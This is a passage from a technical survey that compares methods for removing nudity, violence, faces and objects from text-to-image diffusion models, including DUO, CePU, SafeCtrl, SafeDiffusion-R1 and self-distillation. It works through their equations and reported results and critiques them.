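Violence was harder to remove than nudity. Park and colleagues attribute this to violence being more abstract and varied. The success rates were lower and the results depended more on $\beta$, with an FID of 13.37 at a $\beta$ of 1,000 but 18.28 at 500. GPT-4o judged whether a picture might be offensive, threatening or otherwise cause anxiety, so the test measured something broader than violence.

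DUO also blocked Concept Inversion without producing safe images. Under this attack, its model produced completely corrupted images, which a nudity detector would not flag. Park and colleagues observed that they could hardly block the attack unless the output moved far away from normal pictures. The model withholds the unsafe image but has not learned to replace it with a clothed figure.

Removing a concept can also damage images of harmless things that look like it. To test this, Park and colleagues generated ketchup, tomato sauce and strawberry jam after removing violence, including blood. They report that DUO preserved these images well compared with earlier methods, but acknowledge that images of very similar subjects may still get worse. They also applied DUO to Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer, and FID did not get worse (21.83 before, 20.49 after with a $\beta$ of 250).

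### Why few-step models are different

Many image generators now produce a picture in one to eight steps instead of 50 to 100. Developers make them by distillation, which trains a fast model to imitate a slow one. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Patel, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that DUO and AlignGuard use the wrong measure of error for these models.

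An ordinary diffusion model's noise estimate implies a guess at the finished image:

$$F_\theta(x_t) = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The squared error of this guess is the squared error of the noise estimate times $(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t$. A model that becomes worse at estimating the noise in an unsafe image therefore also becomes worse at reconstructing it. Latent consistency models, a common type of few-step model, instead compute the finished image as

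$$f_\theta(x_t) = c_{\mathrm{skip}}(t)\,x_t + c_{\mathrm{out}}(t)\,F_\theta(x_t),$$

where the two coefficients depend on the step. The fixed relation between the errors then holds only if $c_{\mathrm{skip}}$ is 0 and $c_{\mathrm{out}}$ is 1.

Patel and colleagues tried using the error of the finished image directly, but this did not work well either. They explain that this approach does not account for the fact that a consistency model's guesses from different noise levels should agree, which is what lets the model skip steps.

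### Training on consistency

Their method, Consistency-enforced Preference-driven Unlearning (CePU), measures this agreement. It adds the same noise to an image at two levels, 20 steps apart on the original schedule, and compares the model's guesses at the finished image:

$$d_\theta(x, c) = \big\lVert f_\theta(x_t, c) - \mathrm{sg}\big(f_\theta(x_{t-20}, c)\big) \big\rVert^2$$

CePU replaces the noise error in the Diffusion-DPO loss with this consistency error. Training makes the model's guesses agree more than the reference model's do for the safe picture, and less for the unsafe one. Both pictures are paired with the unsafe prompt, so CePU's loss depends on the prompt in a way that DUO's does not, although CePU also leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged. A retention term keeps the model's guesses for the safe picture under the safe prompt close to the reference model's.

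The new measure is a heuristic. The differences between successive guesses add up to the total error of the final guess, but CePU squares each difference separately and ignores how they combine. Suppose an image is a single number. The trained model's guesses change by 1 and then by −1, for a total error of 0, while the reference model's change by 0 and then by 1, for a total error of 1. The trained model is more accurate, yet its squared changes add up to 2 and the reference model's to 1, so CePU's measure ranks it as worse. Patel and colleagues give this counterexample and rely on experiments to show that the method works.

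### What CePU achieved

For nudity, Patel and colleagues trained every preference method on the same image pairs, made with SDEdit from 800 pairs of prompts. They tested three few-step models with four generation steps, and their main nudity comparison covers two, DreamShaper-V8-LCM and SD-Turbo. The test prompts came from I2P and five adversarial collections. The table shows how many exposed body parts NudeNet found and how much training changed the pictures for harmless prompts, measured by LPIPS, where 0 means no change.

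| Method | DreamShaper: body parts | DreamShaper: LPIPS | SD-Turbo: body parts | SD-Turbo: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,120 | 0 | 876 | 0 |
| ESD-x | 941 | 0.184 | 683 | 0.054 |
| ESD-u | 648 | 0.274 | 33 | 0.479 |
| FADE | 57 | 0.413 | 147 | 0.110 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 260 | 0.077 | 60 | 0.157 |
| DUO | 301 | 0.054 | 98 | 0.084 |
| PSO | 158 | 0.107 | 143 | 0.090 |
| AlignGuard | 217 | 0.101 | 16 | 0.137 |
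| CePU | 130 | 0.083 | 6 | 0.079 |

FADE is an erasure method designed to protect related concepts. PSO is a preference method for few-step models and was not designed for safety.

CePU left the fewest detected body parts of any preference method on both models, and it changed harmless pictures moderately. FADE left fewer on DreamShaper but changed harmless pictures far more. The older preference methods also worked, and even DUO removed about 90% of the detections. For nudity, then, the mismatch between the errors seems to make training less effective without preventing it from working.

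In the table, plain Diffusion-DPO, trained on the same pairs but without DUO's extra term, removed slightly more nudity than DUO but changed harmless pictures more. This suggests that the pairs and the preference loss account for most of the removal, while the extra term mainly protects other images, as Park and colleagues intended.

CePU's advantage was clearer when the aim was to remove a celebrity's face. Before training, a classifier recognised Angelina Jolie in 61% of DreamShaper-V8's pictures of her. All five preference methods reduced this to zero, but they also damaged its pictures of four other celebrities. Recognition of those four fell from 68% to 55% with CePU, to 33% with AlignGuard and to 26% with DUO. Removal was less complete on the older DreamShaper-V7, where the classifier still recognised Jolie in 19% of pictures after CePU.

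An object such as a golf ball has no natural safe counterpart, so for objects Patel and colleagues dropped the preferred image from the loss and kept the retention term. Averaged over ten object classes, recognition of the removed class fell from 64% to zero, while recognition of the other nine fell from 62% to 61%.

CePU's results may be biased because the weight of its retention term was tuned on I2P and the same celebrities used to test it.

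A developer could also make the slow model safe and then distil it. Patel and colleagues tried this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using DUO for the safety training. The fast model had 20 nudity detections on I2P, compared with 19 when they distilled first and then applied CePU. The two models had almost the same CLIPScore. CePU took about 15 minutes on one graphics card, whereas distillation took about 24 hours on four. CePU's main benefit here is that a developer can correct a fast model without distilling it again.

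### Changing only the unsafe region

DUO and CePU change weights used to generate every image. *SafeCtrl* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead freezes the whole image model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, and adds a small module beside its attention layers.

One part of the module locates unsafe content. It compares the features at each position in the developing image with trained vectors that represent unsafe concepts, and produces a mask $M$ with high values where they match. The other part computes an alternative cross-attention output $Z'$ from the same prompt. At each position, the module blends this with the original output $Z$:

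$$Z_{\mathrm{new}} = Z \odot (1 - M) + Z' \odot M$$

Where the mask is 0, the original output passes through unchanged. Where it is 1, the safe alternative replaces it.

Zhang and colleagues train the part that computes $Z'$ with DPO on pairs of whole images, one safe and one unsafe. The mask is used only during generation. They present this as a way to avoid marking unsafe regions by hand, but the detector does need marked regions and was trained on ten images per concept.

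On I2P, NudeNet detections fell from 586 to 55, compared with 111 for MACE, the next-best method tested, and 180 for ESD-u. On COCO captions, FID rose slightly from 14.87 to 15.18, and CLIPScore fell from 31.53 to 31.30. When Zhang and colleagues applied the safe alternative to the whole picture, detections fell to 48, but FID on I2P worsened from 12.14 to 20.69. The mask therefore helps preserve the rest of the image but leaves a few more detections.

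Zhang and colleagues measured the detector's accuracy only on cars, faces and horses, for which marked images exist. For violence-related concepts, they show only examples, such as a gun that becomes a toy. The detector also works poorly while the image is still very noisy, so SafeCtrl acts mainly in the later steps. That may be too late for some scenes, since the blood in the earlier bathroom example was already determined after one step. The main comparison leaves out adversarial prompts and AlignGuard, the closest earlier use of DPO.

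### Data, changes and side effects

| | DUO | CePU | SafeCtrl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 256 edited pairs per concept, of which about 64 suffice for nudity | 800 edited pairs for nudity, 64 for a face | Whole-image pairs, plus ten images per concept with marked regions |
| Prompt in the preference loss | None | The unsafe prompt | Text features feed the trained module |
| What training changes | A LoRA outside the cross-attention layers | A LoRA outside the cross-attention layers | A separate module |
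| Protection for other images | Matches the original model on pure noise | Matches the original model on safe pictures and prompts | Leaves the original weights and unmarked regions alone |

SafeCtrl does the most to preserve harmless parts of a picture, but it depends on finding the unsafe region, and anyone who has the files can run the original model without the module. DUO and CePU need no detector during generation, and a developer can merge their changes into the weights before release. But they risk altering harmless pictures that share features with unsafe ones.

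## Is it better to train on the model's own current images?

AlignGuard, DUO and CePU learn from image pairs that their developers made before training began. In online training, the model instead generates new images throughout, and each update depends on their scores.

The argument against fixed pairs is that they go out of date. The unsafe pictures in AlignGuard's pairs come from the original model. After many updates, the model may no longer draw pictures like these, but training still pushes it away from them. It may also have started to draw kinds of unsafe pictures that the pairs don't contain. Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeDiffusion-R1* that a fixed dataset cannot keep track of unsafe content that emerges as the model changes.

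Lamba and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their survey, but point out that training directly on pairs is often more stable and takes less computation. A Diffusion-DPO step on a stored pair needs only four noise estimates, while generating a single new image in 50 steps with classifier-free guidance needs 100. Fixed pairs also avoid a known problem in RLHF, where the model exploits flaws in an automatic score.

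### An early test with a safety classifier

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced an online method called DRaFT. The model generates an image and a second network scores it. The program then works backwards from the score to calculate how to change each weight to raise the score. This requires the score to be differentiable, which means the program can calculate how a small change in any pixel would affect it.

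The backward calculation doesn't have to cover all 50 denoising steps. DRaFT learned faster when the calculation covered only the last step, and the training still affected every step because they all use the same weights. When the score measured beauty, DRaFT learned over 200 times faster than a reinforcement learning method that used the score without this calculation.

In one experiment, the score came from a classifier for "not safe for work" images, and the prompt was "swimsuit", which can mean the garment or a person wearing it. Before training, the model mostly drew people in swimsuits. Afterwards it drew swimsuits laid flat, with nobody in them. Clark and colleagues give no rates for this test, so it only illustrates that a safety score can change how a model interprets an ambiguous prompt. A flat garment is a correct response to "swimsuit", but it would not help a user who wanted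 a swimmer.

Their other experiments show how a model can exploit a score. When they rewarded beauty, the images improved at first but eventually became almost identical. Randomly switching off up to 95% of the scoring network's units did not prevent this. Their most successful way to limit overfitting to a score was to scale down the trained LoRA afterwards, which moves the model partway back to its original state.

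In another experiment, Clark and colleagues trained the model to draw animals such as mice so that an image classifier would mistake them for cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes but acquired cat-like textures. Similarly, a model trained against a nudity classifier could in principle lower the classifier's score while leaving the nudity visible. A convincing test therefore needs a second classifier that wasn't used in training.

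### A reward that points towards safety

SafeDiffusion-R1 uses the preference network HPS v2, a version of CLIP, as its reward instead of a safety classifier. HPS v2 maps images and texts to vectors of length 1, so the dot product of an image's vector and a text's vector measures how well the two match.

Before training, the program computes a safety direction $v$ in this space. It averages the vectors of five safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and of three unsafe ones, such as "pornographic material". It then subtracts the unsafe average from the safe one and scales the result to length 1:

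$$v = \frac{\bar z_{\mathrm{safe}} - \bar z_{\mathrm{unsafe}}}{\lVert \bar z_{\mathrm{safe}} - \bar z_{\mathrm{unsafe}} \rVert}$$

The dot product of $v$ with a prompt's vector $z_T$ indicates whether the prompt is safe. If it is negative, the program treats the prompt as unsafe and steers its vector towards safety:

$$z_T' = \frac{z_T + \alpha v}{\lVert z_T + \alpha v \rVert}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

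For an unsafe prompt, the reward for an image with vector $z_I$ is $z_I \cdot z_T'$. For a safe prompt, the reward uses the original vector $z_T$ instead. The equations make this distinction, but the published pseudocode steers every prompt. The image model always receives the original prompt, so it has to learn to answer an unsafe request with an image that fits the steered version.

The denominator is the same for every image with the same prompt, so the ranking of these images depends on

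$$z_I \cdot z_T + \alpha\, z_I \cdot v,$$

which is the image's fit to the prompt plus half its fit to the safety direction. The reward therefore still favours images that follow the prompt in other respects.

### One group by hand

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares images generated for the same prompt, in groups of 16 in the main experiments. The images in a group differ because the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, but they all start from the same noise, so they probably share much of their layout, like the edited pairs in DUO.

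Suppose a prompt asks for a nude figure, and the prompt's dot product with the safety direction is −0.25. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the steered vector already has length 1, so the reward is the fit to the prompt plus half the fit to the safety direction. A group of four images might score as follows.

| Image | Fit to prompt | Fit to safety direction | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nude figure | 0.28 | −0.46 | 0.05 | −1.11 |
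| B: partly nude figure | 0.26 | −0.38 | 0.07 | −0.88 |
| C: clothed figure, wrong setting | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| D: clothed figure, right setting | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1.11 |

These values are invented, but the rewards are realistic. Kumar and colleagues report rewards below 0.08 for explicit images and about 0.25 to 0.30 for harmless prompts. Without steering, the reward would depend only on how well the image fits the prompt, so training would favour image A.

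The last column shows the advantage, which determines how strongly training favours or discourages an image. It is the image's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here the average is 0.145 and the standard deviation is 0.086, so image D has an advantage of $(0.24 - 0.145)/0.086 \approx 1.11$.

Dividing by the standard deviation stops unsafe prompts from dominating training. The rewards for a harmless prompt might span a much narrower range, such as 0.25, 0.26, 0.29 and 0.30. Their advantages are −1.21, −0.73, 0.73 and 1.21, so this prompt has about as much influence as the unsafe one.

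The drawback is that an image's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with those of the other images. If all four images were explicit, with rewards of 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07, the last one would have an advantage of 1.34. Training would make this explicit image more likely because the other three had lower rewards.

### The clipped update

Because each denoising step follows a Gaussian distribution, the program can calculate how probable the step was. It stores these probabilities when it generates the images. As the weights change, it computes the ratio $\rho$ of each step's new probability to the old one, and it adjusts the weights to increase

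$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \varepsilon = 0.0001$$

The clip function keeps $\rho$ between 0.9999 and 1.0001. For image D, making the denoising steps more probable improves the training objective only until $\rho$ reaches 1.0001, and for image A, making them less probable improves it only until $\rho$ falls to 0.9999. The program goes over each batch three times before it generates new images with the updated model.

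A KL penalty also discourages large changes. Kumar and colleagues seem to define it as measuring the change since the last batch of images, not since the start of training. If so, it keeps the change in each round small but, unlike the frozen reference model in DPO, doesn't limit how far the model can drift overall.

Kumar and colleagues trained a small LoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.4 without needing to collect any images. They used about 1,900 prompts for nudity, written by the language model Grok, and more than 7,100 harmless prompts about the number, colour and position of objects. One training run took about 72 GPU-hours, compared with about 14 for AlignGuard's seven experts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the hardware was different.

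### Two variants behind one headline

Kumar and colleagues summarise their results as 15 nudity detections and 18.07% inappropriate images on I2P. These numbers come from two different models.

| Model | Exposed body parts (NudeNet) | Inappropriate images (Q16) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unmodified | 646 | 48.9% |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, standard | 31 | 18.07% |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, unsafe phrases only | 15 | 33.43% |

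The variant with 15 detections has no safe phrases in its reward and only penalises images for being close to unsafe phrases. It removed slightly more nudity than the standard version but was much less effective against other unsafe content. Its rates for harassment (39.56%) and illegal activity (40.44%) were slightly higher than the unmodified model's (37.5% and 40.0%).

The standard version improved in all seven categories, although all its unsafe training prompts were about nudity. Kumar and colleagues present this as generalisation to kinds of harm absent from training. The reward explains some of the improvement. One of the safe phrases is "a non-violent, non-sexual image" and another rules out gore and weapons, so the safety direction already contains information about violence. But hateful images and images of self-harm also fell by about two thirds, and none of the phrases mentions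 hate or self-harm.

Small changes to the reward can ruin the model. Kumar and colleagues tried rewarding the model for not matching the nudity prompts. On those prompts, this lowered the average unsafe score from 0.99 to 0.018, but FID rose from 90.91 to 167.49 because the model had learned to draw shapeless images that matched no prompt. With the steered reward, the unsafe score fell further, to 0.002, and FID rose only to 98.52. Another variant used a more varied list of safe phrases, and its score on GenEval, a test of prompt-following, fell to 10.8%. SafeDiffusion-R1 does not need a specially trained safety classifier, but its success depends on a few well-chosen phrases.

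### Better prompt-following, worse FID

GenEval has 553 prompts that test whether a model draws the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The unmodified model scored 42.08% and the standard SafeDiffusion-R1 scored 47.83%. Most of this gain came from prompts that ask for two objects, where accuracy rose from 39.65% to 61.36%. Accuracy on counting prompts fell slightly.

This improvement probably has little to do with safety training, because the 7,100 harmless training prompts resemble those in GenEval. A model trained on the nudity prompts alone scored 44.12%, so about two thirds of the gain depends on training with the harmless prompts. Still, the nudity training alone did not reduce the score.

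FID, by contrast, worsened from 37.35 to 52.28 on COCO captions. ESD and UCE did much better, at 40.73 and 37.41. Kumar and colleagues attribute the increase to training on generated images, which differ from COCO's photographs, and argue that a higher FID here doesn't mean the images look worse. The reward may also contribute, since Clark and colleagues found that training a model to raise its HPS v2 score generally made its images more colourful and less photorealistic. Such images would be further from COCO's photographs even if people liked them. CLIPScore hardly changed (0.313 before, 0.311 after), so the images still matched their captions.

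In these results, online training preserved prompt-following but changed the general look of the images more than some much simpler methods did. The results therefore do not support the claim that online training avoids damage to the rest of the model.

### Did it beat training on fixed pairs?

Kumar and colleagues compare their model, SafeDiffusion-R1, with AlignGuard, which they call by its earlier name, SafetyDPO. They list 31 nudity detections for SafeDiffusion-R1 and 425 for SafetyDPO. But the SafetyDPO version they list is based on Stable Diffusion 2.1, while SafeDiffusion-R1 is based on 1.4. They give no count for the unmodified 2.1, so we can't tell how much nudity SafetyDPO removed or how the two methods would compare on the same model.

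The comparison on inappropriate images has a different problem. The overall rate listed for SafetyDPO, 19.82%, is lower than its rate in every category.

| Category | SafetyDPO | SafeDiffusion-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | not supported | 16.02% |
| Harassment | 22.59% | 25.12% |
| Violence | 32.43% | 17.33% |
| Self-harm | 33.33% | 15.86% |
| Sexual | 20.7% | 11.60% |
| Shocking | not supported | 14.60% |
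| Illegal activity | 30.30% | 26.00% |
| Overall, as published | 19.82% | 18.07% |
| Average of the five shared categories | 27.9% | 19.2% |

SafetyDPO's reported average of 19.9% can't be right, because it is lower than all five rates that go into it. Those rates add up to 139.35, and dividing by seven gives 19.9%, so the two missing categories, hate and shocking content, probably counted as zero. This mistake makes SafetyDPO look better than it should. SafeDiffusion-R1 leads by almost nine points over the five categories with results for both, compared with two points in the reported averages. It is also odd that the missing categories are marked "not supported", since AlignGuard has an expert for each. AlignGuard's own tests gave an IP of 0.11 on I2P, with different classifiers and a different base model.

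Even a correct comparison of these two models would not settle whether online training is better, because they also differ in their prompts and training signal. A fairer test would be to rank one batch of images with the steered reward, turn them into fixed pairs, and train a second copy of the same model on them with Diffusion-DPO. Kumar and colleagues do not report such a test. They have shown that online training can remove a great deal of unsafe content without prepared images, but not that it works because the images are new.

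### Training a controller instead of the generator

Online training can also leave the image model unchanged. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) freezes the model and trains a small separate network, the policy, to correct the noise estimate during sampling. SLD makes the same kind of correction by a fixed rule, whereas the policy learns when to intervene and how strongly.

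In a 50-step generation, the policy acts every five steps. It receives summary statistics of the latent and the noise estimate, and a prediction of how unsafe the finished image will be. Another small network, the probe, makes this prediction. Han and Lee trained it to imitate the combined scores of NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service. The policy also has a memory of earlier steps, so it can respond to a sudden rise in the predicted score.

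Its action is a number $a_t$ between 0 and 1, which changes the guided noise estimate as follows:

$$\tilde\epsilon_t = \epsilon_t^{\mathrm{guided}} - 3\,a_t\,d_t$$

The vector $d_t$ contains the part of the prompt's influence that points towards unsafe content. To find it, the program computes how far the prompt moves the noise estimate from the unconditional one, and how far a text about unsafe concepts moves it. $d_t$ equals the smaller of the two movements wherever they have the same sign and the unsafe one is at least 0.05, and is zero everywhere else.

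In the earlier single-element example, the unconditional estimate is 0.2, the prompt's estimate is 0.6, and guidance at a scale of 7.5 gives 3.2. If the estimate for the unsafe text is 0.5, the prompt's movement is 0.4 and the unsafe text's is 0.3, so $d_t$ is 0.3. At full strength, the policy lowers the result to $3.2 - 3 \times 0.3 = 2.3$. At half strength the result is 2.75, and with $a_t = 0$ it stays at 3.2. Guidance multiplies the prompt's movement by 7.5, and the policy can subtract at most three times that movement, so it never removes more than 40% of the prompt's guided movement on any element.

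The policy receives a reward after each action. With $\hat s$ for the probe's unsafe score and $z_t^{\mathrm{base}}$ for the latent without the intervention, this reward is

$$r_t = \lambda_t\,(\hat s_{\mathrm{before}} - \hat s_{\mathrm{after}}) - 0.001\,a_t^2 - 0.05\,\lVert z_t - z_t^{\mathrm{base}} \rVert^2$$

The weight $\lambda_t$ rises from 0.1 to 1 during generation because the probe's input resembles the finished image more closely in later steps. The second term is meant to discourage unnecessary intervention, but it is never more than 0.001, so most of the restraint must come from the other terms. When the image is finished, the policy receives a further reward for beauty, safety and fit to the prompt:

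$$r_{\mathrm{final}} = \text{beauty} - \text{unsafe score} + 0.5 \times \text{CLIPScore}$$

The beauty score normally runs from 1 to 10 and the unsafe score from 0 to 1. Unless Han and Lee rescaled them, one extra point of beauty counts as much as turning a completely unsafe image into a safe one.

They trained a separate policy for each of three versions of Stable Diffusion, using 1,400 I2P prompts and 1,400 harmless COCO captions. They tested on 647 other I2P prompts and on adversarial versions of them, made with attacks such as SneakyPrompt and Ring-A-Bell. The table shows the share of unsafe images according to the detectors used in training and to Q16, which was not part of the reward. Overall, SAFREE was the strongest of the five existing methods in these tests.

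| Base model | Method | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts | Ordinary, Q16 | Adversarial, Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| 1.5 | SAFREE | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | Learned policy | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 2.0 | None | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 2.0 | SAFREE | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 2.0 | Learned policy | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
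| 3.0 | None | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 3.0 | SAFREE | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | Learned policy | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The policy cuts the rate of unsafe images by half or slightly more, and the Q16 results suggest that it did not simply learn to fool its training detectors. Its advantage over SAFREE is small, though clearer on adversarial prompts. On ordinary prompts, the training detectors show a tie for versions 1.5 and 3.0. A difference of 0.02 on these prompts is about 13 images and may not mean much, because Han and Lee report two values for version 1.5 that differ by the same amount, 0.21 in the main comparison and 0.19 in a later test.

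The worst images are still a problem. For version 1.5, Han and Lee recorded the highest unsafe score in each batch of 25 images. The average of these scores fell from 0.95 to 0.68, which is still above the 0.5 threshold for an unsafe image. A user who generates 25 images from prompts like these can therefore typically expect at least one to be unsafe.

Image quality also stayed closer to the original than with SAFREE. On version 1.5, FID rose from 14.43 to 15.76 with the policy and to 17.12 with SAFREE. When Han and Lee replaced the learned action with a constant strength of 0.5, FID was 17.21 and the average worst score rose to 0.76. This comparison is the best evidence that learning how strongly to intervene helps. Removing the rewards during generation also raised the share of unsafe images on ordinary prompts to 0.31.

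Intervening more often makes images safer but slows generation. On version 1.5, intervening at every step instead of every five lowered the unsafe share from 0.21 to 0.17 and roughly doubled the generation time. Intervening every six steps raised the unsafe share to 0.34. For version 3.0, Han and Lee chose an interval of four steps, but an interval of three gave a lower unsafe share (0.17 instead of 0.23) and a better FID (14.48 instead of 16.31) and took about a quarter more time.

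Because the policy monitors the whole process, it can also respond to attacks that begin partway through. In one test, generation started with a safe prompt, then the attacker switched to an unsafe one and altered the latent. When this happened halfway through, 72% of the unprotected model's images were unsafe, compared with 58% under SLD's maximum setting and 33% with the policy. A later attack left the policy less time to correct the image, and the share of unsafe images with the policy rose to 48%. However, anyone who can change the latent during generation already controls the sampling program and could switch the policy off.

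## In what sense is self-distillation preference alignment?

Preference training starts from judgements about images, whereas SDD needs only the name of a concept. But the published objectives imply that SDD's target is the same model that would result from training with a KL penalty and a reward that is higher for images showing less of the concept.

### From noise estimates to distributions

SDD's loss compares noise estimates, while a reward applies to finished images. Concept Ablation, the method that makes a model treat "Grumpy Cat" like plain "cat", supplies the connection. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, wanted the pictures for an unwanted concept $u$ to have the same distribution as the pictures for a replacement $a$. They measured the difference as a KL divergence between denoising paths:

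$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_{0:T} \mid a)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid u)\big)$$

As in the derivation of Diffusion-DPO, a path splits into Gaussian steps whose means depend on the noise estimates, so this divergence is a sum over steps. Both models add the same amount of fresh noise, so each term is the squared distance between two means, divided by twice the variance. That makes it a multiple of

$$\lVert \epsilon(x_t, a) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, u) \rVert^2.$$

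Matching the noise estimates therefore minimises the divergence between the paths. The finished images can't diverge more than the paths do, so they become similar too.

To save time and memory, Kumari and colleagues added noise to finished images instead of sampling the paths, and they took the estimate for $a$ from the model being trained, with a stop-gradient, instead of keeping a frozen copy. The resulting loss is the same as SDD's, except that SDD replaces $a$ with the empty prompt. Kim and colleagues cite the KL result in their SDD paper.

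A KL divergence changes when its two distributions are swapped. Kumari and colleagues' main version averages the loss over pictures of the replacement, such as ordinary cats. SDD averages it over pictures of the unwanted concept, which roughly corresponds to the reversed divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p)$. Reward training with a KL penalty is equivalent to minimizing a divergence in this same direction, with the optimal model in place of $p$. Kumari and colleagues tested the reversed version and found it marginally better for artistic styles but worse for specific characters.

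Their other experiments resemble the two halves of a preference loss. In one, they trained the model on pictures of random cats captioned "Grumpy Cat", which is like training only on preferred images. This worked, but it was slower than matching noise estimates and gave no better results. In the other, they raised the model's error on pictures of the unwanted concept, which is like training only on rejected images. With longer training, the model's output became noisy, and it got worse at generating related concepts.

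Matching noise estimates took about five minutes per concept. It also cut the share of near-copies of training images from 60.1% to 0.3% for eight captions that had often produced them. But the removal depended on the prompt. After Kumari and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, the model still generated *The Starry Night* when the prompt included its title.

### The implied reward

Take the original model with the unwanted concept as its prompt, $p(x \mid u)$, as the reference model. The best model for a reward $r$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$ is then proportional to $p(x \mid u)\exp(r(x)/\beta)$. SDD's target is $p(x)$, the original model without a prompt. The two are equal if

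$$\exp\big(r(x)/\beta\big) \;\propto\; \frac{p(x)}{p(x \mid u)} = \frac{p(u)}{p(u \mid x)},$$

where the last step is Bayes' rule. Taking logarithms gives the reward:

$$r(x) = -\beta \log p(u \mid x) + \text{constant}$$

Without the constant, an image that fits "nudity" with probability $p(u \mid x) = 0.9$ has a reward of $0.1\beta$, and one that fits it with probability 0.01 has a reward of $4.6\beta$.

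ESD has the same kind of reward, only stronger. Gandikota and colleagues state their target as a distribution proportional to $p(x)/p(u \mid x)^\eta$, where $\eta$ is the strength of the reversal. The same calculation then gives

$$r(x) = -(\eta + 1)\,\beta \log p(u \mid x) + \text{constant}.$$

At strength 3, the reward is four times SDD's. At strength 0, ESD's target is the unconditional model, just like SDD's.

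### A case with two outcomes

Suppose a model can generate only two images, one safe and one unsafe. It generates the unsafe image 10% of the time without a prompt and 80% of the time with the concept as its prompt. The prompt raises the odds of the unsafe image from 1:9 to 4:1, a factor of 36, so SDD's implied reward is $\beta \log 36$, or about $3.58\beta$, higher for the safe image than for the unsafe one.

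Successful self-distillation divides the odds by 36 again and brings the unsafe rate down to 10%. The loss is zero at that rate. If training overshot to 5%, the loss would push the rate back up.

A preference loss has no such stopping point if the safe picture wins every comparison, as it does in AlignGuard's pairs. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 at the start to 0.027 when the unsafe rate reaches 10%, and to 0.0025 when it reaches 1%. The loss keeps falling towards zero as the unsafe rate does, although its gradient becomes very small.

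| Training | Unsafe rate at the optimum |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| SDD | 10% |
| ESD, strength 1 | 0.3% |
| ESD, strength 3 | 0.0002% |
| DPO, safe picture wins 36 of 37 comparisons | 10% |
| DPO, safe picture always wins | 0%, approached but never reached |

The fifth row shows the exact correspondence. With $\beta = 1$, a reward difference of $\log 36$ gives the safe picture a 36-in-37 chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO on comparisons that the safe picture wins 36 times out of 37 would have the same optimum as SDD.

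These rates leave out classifier-free guidance. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the model without SDD training would draw the unsafe picture almost every time. The SDD model would still draw it 10% of the time, because its predictions with and without the prompt are the same, which leaves guidance no difference to amplify. SDD therefore makes the model only as safe as it is without a prompt.

### Why ESD misses its ideal rates

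ESD's measured results are far worse than you would expect from the table. Incomplete training is one possible reason. Another is that ESD's target distribution describes finished images, but training requires a noise estimate for every noisy latent, and reversed guidance only approximates the correct estimate.

A half-denoised latent might be equally likely to become a nude picture, with $p(u \mid x) = 0.9$, or a clothed one, with $p(u \mid x) = 0.1$. At strength 1, the target distribution weights this latent by the average of 1/0.9 and 1/0.1, or about 5.6. Guidance instead averages the two probabilities to get 0.5 and then inverts that, which gives a weight of only 2. Guidance therefore undervalues latents that could still turn out safe. *EGLOCE* (2026) likewise describes ordinary classifier-free guidance as an approximation. SDD avoids this particular error because its target has no reversed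 term.

One remedy for sampling methods is to adjust the guidance strength at each step according to the estimated probability that the image shows the concept. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) reports that the strength in Dynamic Negative Guidance, an earlier method of this kind, becomes extremely sensitive to errors in that estimate when the probability is near 1.

*Obliviate* (2026) tested reversed guidance as a training target for autoregressive image generators, which build a picture piece by piece. A larger fixed strength generally removed more of the concept but made the models less useful, and FID became much worse on one of them, EMU3-Gen.

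### Where the analogy fails

Almost any change from one distribution to another has an implied reward, since the reward can be defined as $\beta$ times the logarithm of their ratio, so the existence of one proves little alone. SDD's implied reward is informative because it has a simple form that shows exactly what training favours and ignores.

The implied reward depends on $p(u \mid x)$, which comes from the associations between words and pictures that the model learned from web captions, not from people's opinions or comparisons of images. If the model associates "nudity" equally strongly with Giorgione's *Sleeping Venus* and a pornographic photograph, the two have the same implied reward.

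The derivation also treats $p(x)$ as fixed. In SDD, the teacher changes during training and the unconditional estimate can drift, which changes the implied reward.

The parameter $\beta$ also has no practical meaning here. In preference training, a smaller $\beta$ allows the model to move further from the reference. In SDD, the implied reward shrinks along with $\beta$, so the target stays the same. ESD's strength parameter comes closer to controlling how far the model moves, since raising it has the same effect as lowering $\beta$ while keeping SDD's reward fixed.

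### Adding human judgement

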